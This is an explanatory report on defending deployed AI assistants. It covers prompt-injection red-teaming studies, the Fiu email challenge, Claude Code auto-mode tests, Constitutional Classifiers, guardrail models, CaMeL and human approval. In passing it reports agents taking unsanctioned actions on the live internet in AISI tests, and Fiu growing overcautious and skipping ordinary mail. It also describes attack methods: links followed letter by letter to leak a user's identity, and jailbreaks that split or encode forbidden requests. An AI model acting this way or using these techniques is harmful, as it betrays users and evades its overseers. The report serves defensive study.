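The researchers ran two published attack programs against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and attacked both copies with three methods not used in their training. The most successful of these methods made the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection follow the attacker's instructions in 47.5% of tasks, compared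 with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

Press reports of this finding in November 2026 said that extra training had left agents easier to hijack. That is true only compared with agents trained on the smaller collection. According to *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026), the researchers had chosen the 40 test tasks from those that simple attacks already broke. Both copies were therefore probably much safer than the original model.

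The test was also small. The 47.5% and 27.5% figures represent 19 tasks and 11 tasks, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in ten. The researchers repeated the comparison with a different training method and with a Llama model. The larger collection gave the weaker agent in three of the four settings, but outside the original comparison the difference was only one or two tasks. The study is therefore good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a safer agent, but rather weak evidence that it makes an agent less safe.

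He and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Once an attack program finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it earns its reward by using that trick everywhere. Both programs had features meant to keep the attacks varied, but these only measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. As a result, even thousands of these attacks train a model against only a few distinct tricks.

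Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards new ideas instead. A language model describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, and the system reduces these descriptions to a short dictionary of strategies. For each new attack, it estimates a score E between 0 and 1, for how fully the strategies already in the dictionary explain it. The attack program then earns a bonus of

s(1 − E),

where s is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed. A reworded copy of an old trick has an E near 1 and earns almost nothing.

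Some models were trained on PIPETTE's attacks with a method that also rewards finishing the user's task. They followed between 0% and 10% of injections from attackers who had about 250 tries at each task. Training against attacks often makes an agent overcautious, and one older method cut the share of ordinary tasks that the Llama model finished from 40% to 15%. After the PIPETTE training, though, Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. These results come from the developers' own tests on small models, and most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke also had excellent results in their developers' tests.

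### Six thousand emails to one assistant

In Fernando Irarrázaval's email challenge, a short prompt protected a secret held by an assistant with a public email address, although the evidence so far suggests that such a prompt would fail within a day. In February 2026 he posted the address of the assistant, Fiu, on the forum Hacker News. Fiu ran on Claude Opus 4.6 through OpenClaw, a program for personal AI agents. Its safety prompt, about 15 lines long, told the model never to reveal a file of secrets, and never to run commands, change its own files or send data elsewhere because of something in an email.

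*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) reports that 1,600 people sent the agent 4,000 emails in three days. They wrote about emergencies and compliance audits, posed as administrators and tried several languages. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports that by June about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts, none of which got the agent to leak the secret.

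The upper limit of 0.05% given earlier counts every email separately. If each person's emails were much alike, it is safer to count people instead, which raises the limit to 0.15%. Either limit is far better than any result in the AgentDojo table, and the finding deserves to be taken seriously even though it came from a hobby project. Two thousand people took part, four times as many as in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, where the entrants between them beat every challenge.

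The attempts were not very independent, however, because Fiu had a memory. Around the five-hundredth email, it recorded in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. It began to skip messages as probable attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. When somebody congratulated it on the project's popularity, it replied that this might be an attempt to build rapport before asking for secrets. An attack on the travel company would arrive among ordinary messages from hotels, so the assistant would have no such warning. If it were as suspicious as Fiu, it would also be of little use to the hotels.

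Most of the attempts weren't adaptive either. Irarrázaval says they were mainly single emails. He would have liked Fiu to answer every one, he says, because each reply gives an attacker information. He considers a patient attacker with 20 exchanges more dangerous than someone who sends 20 variations at once. The control experiment by Jain and colleagues supports his view, since attackers with no memory of earlier replies won none of their 36 battles.

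That benchmark also includes Opus 4.6, the model that Fiu ran on. In the password scenario, Opus worked as a coding assistant whose input contained a previous user's secret. It leaked the secret in 9 of the first 15 battles. When Jain and colleagues repeated the scenario with more battles, Opus leaked the secret in 30 of 60, and then in 38 of 60 when it was also the only attacker. In one battle, Opus refused a direct request for the password but later printed the password while explaining how to encode a database address.

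These results are compatible with Fiu's. The coding assistant already had the password in the text it was processing, so it could leak the password by accident, while Fiu would have had to open a file that its prompt had forbidden. Opus also resisted other attacks very well. It never accepted the research paper because of forged reviewer scores, which fooled Gemini in 26 of 60 battles. A model can protect secrets very well in one job and poorly in another, so the travel company can't use Fiu's record to predict how its own assistant will do.

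It is also unclear how much Fiu's prompt helped. Irarrázaval concludes that simple instructions work, but he also thinks nobody succeeded probably because the model was capable. He didn't run the challenge without the prompt or with a weaker model, so the results can't separate the prompt's effect from the model's. Willison credits the training that developers now do against injections, and the AgentDojo results are consistent with this. Changing the model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5 Mini lowered the static attack success rate from 30% to zero, while neither prompt lowered Gemini's rate by more than nine points. Most likely, the prompt told Fiu what to protect, and training made it follow that instruction.

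### Seven hundred and twenty attempts on Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a July 2026 test of auto mode, Claude Code's automatic safety check. This test separates the effects of the safeguards better. The outside firm, Trajectory Labs, ran its 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, with and without such a check.

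| Agent | Without the automatic check | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 19.03% | 5.83% |

None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode. The upper limit on the success rate is therefore 0.4% if counted by run, or 4.2% if counted by scenario.

Without auto mode, 0.09% of attacks on the three Claude models succeeded, which is about two in 2,160 if each model faced 720 attempts. That left auto mode almost nothing to stop, and a fall from two successes to none could easily be luck. Most of the protection must have come from something already in place, probably training. Claude Code's system prompt may also have contributed, but the evaluation did not vary it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, auto mode made a large difference, cutting successes from about 137 to 42.

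Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic and optimised them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The attackers were skilled and adapted their attacks to Opus 4.7, but they did not adjust them after seeing how the newer models or auto mode responded. In the replays by Jain and colleagues, attacks lost most of their effectiveness when they were moved to a different model. But Trajectory Labs' attacks still worked on GPT-5.6 Sol 19% of the time, and text designed to fool one Claude model should work better on its successors than on a rival company's model. The result is impressive, though it doesn't show what would happen if someone spent a month attacking Opus 5 itself.

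The comparison between companies deserves more caution. Anthropic paid for the test and chose to publish it. The two companies' models ran at different levels of reasoning effort, and OpenAI released a new version of its check shortly before the article came out. Trajectory Labs used its own browser tool, so the test did not include either company's built-in browser protections.

Anthropic describes a tougher test of the classifier in the same article. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks meant to find the classifier's weak points, and Anthropic then strengthened it. Across the attacks Apollo shared and a set it withheld, the share the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. These figures are for the classifier alone, so they don't conflict with the zero for the whole system, but they suggest how the classifier performs when attackers target it.

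Willison wanted independent confirmation of the 720 results. Within weeks, a researcher reported a different kind of attack that usually worked against auto mode.

Willison also describes a July attack on a safeguard in Claude's chat product. Claude can fetch web pages, and to stop it from leaking data through web addresses, Anthropic let it visit only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from a page it had already fetched. Ayush Paul exploited the last permission. He built a site that told AI assistants to identify their user by following links one letter at a time, so the sequence of pages Claude visited spelled out the answer. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and fixed it by removing that permission. The attack depended on a detail of one product's rules, so a test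 set prepared on an older model would probably not have included it.

### System cards in late 2026

Developers' own figures for their newest models continue the trend. Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet" when it was released in July. The low attack success rates quoted earlier, 0.2% on one try and 2.0% after 15, are for Opus 5, and Opus 5.5 has since done at least as well. OpenAI's 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol is a better guide to how a model would treat a hotel's email than its 99.99% for GPT-6 Astra, because the Astra figure is for users who try to override the system prompt.

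System cards now include some adaptive tests, such as OpenAI's jailbreak tests of Astra, and operators can use figures for repeated attempts to estimate their risk. If a fraudster made 15 attempts on each of 50 travel companies, and their assistants resisted about as well as Opus 5 did in Anthropic's test, he would get into one on average. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a different and perhaps harder test, 7.9% of attacks on Opus 4.6 had succeeded after 15 rounds. At that rate, he would get into about four.

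## Safeguards that do not depend on the prompt

A fraudster may deceive one travel assistant in 50, or one in four, but what he gets from each depends on what it can do and whether anything outside the model checks its actions. The thief in the chat window faces the same obstacles, plus any filter on his messages and the assistant's replies. The bereaved customer isn't attacking anything and needs a better answer, so these obstacles can only get in her way.

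### Checking conversations as an expert would

An operator can have a second model check each conversation for things that would worry an expert, as the UK's AI Security Institute did in its trial of personal advice. A general-purpose filter may be poor at this. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested three filters on 1,800 simulated messages that two clinicians had labelled. Half described a mental health crisis, and the rest were about matters such as appointments and test results.

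| Filter | Crises caught | Ordinary messages let through |
|---|---|---|
| Verily's crisis filter | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| OpenAI's general moderation model | 41.9% | 99.9% |
| NVIDIA's general safety model | 75.9% | 75.6% |

The comparison favours Verily, the health company where most of the researchers work, because the other two filters don't cover every kind of crisis in the test. Verily's filter is a language model with a detailed prompt, and the researchers used the clinicians' labels to test it rather than to train it. Its prompt is separate from the assistant's, so a customer who talks the assistant out of its instructions doesn't change the filter's instructions.

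The main drawback is false alarms. On 794 messages from another collection, Verily's filter still caught 98.2% of crises but let through only 85.9% of the other messages. If 20 messages in 1,000 involve a crisis, a filter with those rates would catch nearly all 20 and also flag about 138 of the others. Showing a helpline number to 138 people who don't need it is a small nuisance, but an operator couldn't send someone to check on each of them.

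*Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes the same problem with real users. Its researchers had an AI judge check each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. At first, a single flag sent the conversation to clinicians, but they couldn't keep up with the false alarms, so the researchers raised the threshold to three flags out of four. Clinicians also read a random sample of 600 conversations to look for at-risk people who had received no crisis information from either the filter or the chatbot. They found none, which by the rule of three puts the share of such conversations below 0.5%. But if one conversation in 100 involves suicidal thoughts, up to half of those could still have been missed.

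### Safe completions

Filters mostly decide whether a reply goes out, whereas OpenAI changed what the reply contains. Its older models learned to judge a request and then either answer it fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows the weakness of this approach with a question about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 gave precise figures when the question was worded like engineering homework, but refused when asked for the same figures more bluntly.

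For GPT-5, OpenAI trained the model on the safety of its answer instead. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a general answer without the dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests an alternative. Reinforcement learning then gives each reply a reward of

r = h × s,

where s runs from 0 for a serious breach of OpenAI's policy to 1 for none, and h measures helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. An informative refusal can earn a high h if it serves the user's underlying needs.

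With invented scores for the fireworks question, a reply that gives precise figures might get an h of 1 and an s of 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get an h of 0.1 and an s of 1, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that withholds the figures but directs the user to the manufacturer's data sheet might get an h of 0.6 and an s of 1, for a reward of 0.6. If OpenAI added the scores instead of multiplying them, the dangerous reply would get 1, almost as much as the bare refusal's 1.1.

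Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The model trained with the new method gave safer replies when the user's intent was unclear, and was about equally safe otherwise. Its safe replies to malicious requests scored more than a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale. It was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with crime, though the researchers think those failures were mostly less severe. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, against 87% for the old one, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

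GPT-5 also did better than o3, but the two models differ in many other ways. Among unsafe replies to biology questions, 14.7% of GPT-5's could have done moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

This approach partly avoids the problem of honest and dishonest people sending identical messages, because the model doesn't have to tell them apart if one answer is acceptable for both. The drawback is that a professional who really needs the figures goes without them. An operator also can't add this training to a rented model, although it can choose a model that has had it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more cautious. It leaves the model refusing the same requests and changes only how it refuses, with explanations and constructive alternatives. That would suit the bereaved customer, since the assistant should decline to pay her the $400 but tell her who can.

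### From written rules to a filter

The travel company has an easy safeguard against the thief, because refund software can compare a number with 100. No line of ordinary code can decide whether a paragraph of chemistry would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic trains filters for this, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how to make one:

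1. People write a "constitution", a list in plain English of what to allow and what to block. It might allow explanations of household chemicals and block help with obtaining restricted ones.
2. A model trained to be helpful but not harmless writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Software translates these examples, rephrases them and disguises them as known kinds of jailbreak. A model also invents new attacks.
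4. The researchers train one classifier on the inputs and another on the outputs, adding many harmless examples to reduce false alarms.

The output classifier works while the model is still writing. After each token it estimates

pₜ = P(the complete reply will be harmful | the first t tokens),

and the software stops the reply as soon as pₜ passes a threshold. The user may therefore see the start of a forbidden answer but not the rest.

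The constitution is a page of English, like a safety prompt, but it affects users only through a separate model trained solely to label text. Sharma and colleagues also prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do the labelling, using three versions of the prompt. Compared with each prompted version, the trained classifiers blocked more jailbreaks, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less to run. This is unusually direct evidence that training can beat prompting at the same task, although the researchers were testing their own method.

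### What testers broke, and what it cost

Over two months, 183 active testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a model guarded by a prototype filter. They were offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. But the filter also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which probably made it harder to get past.

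Anthropic then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. In a static test with 10,000 generated jailbreaks, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not a statistically significant increase. It also used 23.7% more compute.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a seven-day public challenge in which 339 participants could adapt their attacks to the system. They spent about 3,700 hours trying to get past it on eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for the first five days, but in the last two, four participants got past all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. Participants also had an automatic grader to score their attempts, which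 a real attacker wouldn't have, though a real attacker would have more than a week.

Some attackers split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and had the model reassemble it. Others had the model write its answer in a code that looked innocent when read without the question. Two of these disguises lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other, so attackers have less reason to trust answers they get this way.

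Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closed much of this gap with a classifier that examines the reply together with the question. To reduce computation, they added a lighter check that runs first. In the final system, this check is a probe of the model's hidden states, like the role probes of Ye and colleagues. The model has already calculated those states, so the probe adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the software combines the two scores.

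| System | Serious holes found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (oldest = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final system clearly saves computing: Anthropic says it adds roughly 1% extra. The gain in security is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, testers would be expected to find 3.7 holes in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The refusal rate fell by about a third, to 0.05%, if the starting point is the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured on a system of the older design. The 87% drop that Anthropic advertises starts from 0.38%.

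Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. The researchers add in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. These classifiers seem to make universal jailbreaks hard, but not impossible, to find. That is a real achievement, but it applies only to the few subjects in their constitutions.

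### Filters anyone can download

Most operators can't spend thousands of hours testing a filter, but they can download a guardrail model, a ready-made classifier for harmful requests. Young tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (November 2025). Most of the prompts came from public collections, but Young also wrote 145 new ones, many framed as business or research.

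Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall score, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, but it started at just 56.2%. The two sets aren't quite comparable, since the public one includes hundreds of ordinary conversations that a filter only has to let through. However, Young's figures imply that Qwen3Guard also did much worse on harmful prompts alone, catching about 90% of the public ones and at most 36% of the new ones. It may have seen some of the public prompts in training, or learned to recognise their style.

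There are reasons to discount the result somewhat. Young wrote the new prompts expecting them to work, and at least one is hard to call harmful. In it, someone claiming to work for a supplier asks how to get access to the travel company's supplier database. A hotel might send exactly that message, and blocking it would be a nuisance. Young also couldn't test commercial classifiers such as Anthropic's, because their terms forbid it.

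Guardrail models also have weaknesses. Two of them answered the request instead of labelling it in 11.1% and 13.6% of their responses. The accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the wording of its instructions, so an operator who buys a filter to avoid the limits of prompting may still have to worry about how the filter is prompted.

### Watching accounts

Classifiers can also help a company identify users who keep trying to get past its safeguards. Anthropic suggests monitoring traffic for users who repeatedly set off its classifiers, investigating them, and updating the classifiers if those users have found a way around them. The company can then ban their accounts to limit the number of attempts.

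Repeated flags are stronger evidence of misuse than a single flag. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.05% of an honest person's messages at random, someone who sent 1,000 messages would collect three or more flags only about 1.4% of the time. But false alarms aren't random. A toxicology student might set off the filter every evening, so somebody should read the conversations before closing the account. This review takes staff time and reduces the user's privacy.

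Bans are little use against prompt injection, where the account that carries out the attack belongs to the victim.

### A plan made before the email arrives

Filters for prompt injection have to recognise the attack, and adaptive attackers got past most of those that researchers tested. Other designs assume that the model will sometimes be deceived and restrict what can follow. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) call theirs CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It would handle the customer's question about late check-in at her Lisbon hotel like this:

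1. A planning model receives the customer's question and a list of tools, but never any email. It writes a short program to find the hotel's latest email, extract the check-in time and tell the customer.
2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and labels it with its source and with who may see it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and fills in the blank that the program has left for a time.
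4. The fraudster's request for the booking record reaches only this second model, which can't look anything up. The program contains no line that opens the booking system, and the email can't add one.
5. The software checks each action against the company's rules before carrying it out, and the customer learns that she can check in at midnight.

This is as close as anyone has come to a parameterised query for agents. The email supplies a value but cannot change what the program does next.

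The labels matter when the plan itself includes a risky step. Suppose the customer asks the assistant to send her details to whatever address the hotel has given. The program rightly includes a line that sends her booking record, so the fraudster only has to supply the address. The label on that address shows that it came from an email. If the company's rules allow booking records to go only to addresses in its supplier contracts, the software can block the message or ask a person.

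On AgentDojo, the benchmark that Nasr and colleagues used, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with a guarantee that no injection could break the stated rules, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens on a typical task. Someone has to write the rules, and the guarantee doesn't cover harmful actions that the rules allow.

CaMeL doesn't stop the fraudster from changing midnight to noon, because a false time fits the blank as well as a true one. It also works poorly when the right action depends on a request in an email. If an email reports that a burst pipe has closed a room, the assistant can't plan to move the guests until it has read that email.

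### Two abilities out of three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is simpler to apply. It recommends that an agent have no more than two of three properties in any one session: it processes text that an attacker could have written, has access to private data or sensitive systems, or can change something or communicate with the outside. The rule builds on the lethal trifecta but covers harmful actions as well as data theft, so it would apply to an emailed instruction to issue a $400 refund.

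The travel assistant has all three properties. The company could split the work between one session that reads hotels' emails and another that changes bookings. The first session would have to pass on fixed fields, such as a booking number, a date and a time, rather than a free-written summary, which can carry the fraudster's instructions. The rule is a guide for designers, with no measured success rate, and Meta warns that following it isn't enough to make an agent secure.

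When an agent needs all three properties at once, Meta calls for supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

### Asking a person

Anthropic tested how well human approval works as a safeguard. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Claude Code asked the testers for permission as it worked, and once per session the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

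Auto mode's classifier would have blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers had stopped only six of the 116 it would have allowed, so having a person also check those 116 would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at stake. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But its usage data point the same way, since Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. (Users choose their own mode, so some of that gap may reflect who chooses which.)

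People seem to pay more attention when the decision is bigger. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, though no doubt often for reasons unrelated to safety. The travel company could ask staff to approve the few refunds above $100 and show them the booking and the reason for each. It should probably not ask them to approve every lookup.

### Sandboxes and lists of addresses

The commands in that study were dangerous, but nobody had designed them to fool the classifier. Rehberger designed his attack to get past auto mode, and it usually did. According to Willison, Claude noticed the hostile program in a few runs and tried to shut it down, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

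Rehberger and Willison conclude that an agent that might be exposed to an attacker is safe only in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a virtual machine. The agent gets the files it needs, a restricted network connection and no passwords or keys. A malicious program can still run there, but there is little for it to steal and few ways for it to send data out.

In tests in July 2026, the AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' hacking classifiers. In 19 of 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, in some cases against real people and organisations. A connection that reached only the test machines would have prevented this, whatever the agents believed about their targets.

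A sandbox suits a coding agent better than a travel assistant. The travel assistant needs access to the booking and refund systems to do its job, and those systems hold everything a fraudster wants from the company. The company can instead restrict where information goes.

The web tool in Claude's chat product has a rule of this kind. An injection can persuade Claude to add the user's secrets to a web address, but the tool opens only addresses that the user or a search has supplied. Ayush Paul got round the rule in July 2026, and Anthropic closed the gap by no longer letting Claude follow links on the pages it fetches. That makes the tool less useful, but the engineers could find the exact permission at fault and remove it, which nobody can do with a model's tendency to believe a hotel's email.

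The travel company could similarly let the assistant write only to customers and to addresses in its supplier contracts. That would stop the fraudster who wants a passport number sent to a new address, but not one who has broken into the hotel's email account and can read replies sent there. To keep the passport number from him, the company also needs a rule that hotels get a guest's name and arrival time but never the whole record.

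### What is left for the prompt

Limits like these make the assistant somewhat less useful, depending on where an operator puts them. A $100 cap in the refund software has no downside, because the company never wanted the assistant to pay more by itself. Restricting every response to a hotel's email would make the assistant much less useful. The company can save its strictest limits for actions that are expensive or hard to undo, such as paying money and sending personal data. It might let the assistant move guests to a similar room in the same hotel without asking, since staff can reverse that, and require approval for anything else.

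Such limits can't assess the content of a response. Refund software can't check whether the assistant was kind to the bereaved customer or explained her options correctly. Classifiers and training can help with some of this, but much of it depends on details of one company's business that only the prompt contains.

A prompt can still make a large difference there. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers about mental health, using 22 safety criteria. A system prompt written with teenagers in mind cut the failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%. The benefit was much clearer than in the British trial, probably because there were many more failures to prevent. But about one check in four still failed, so an operator with vulnerable users would also want a crisis filter and people to review what it flags.

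With the cap in software, the travel company no longer has to rely on the prompt to stop the thief. The prompt should still include the $100 limit, so that the assistant doesn't offer refunds that the software will reject. It should also identify the member of staff who can approve more, which the bereaved customer needed to know and the original two rules left out.
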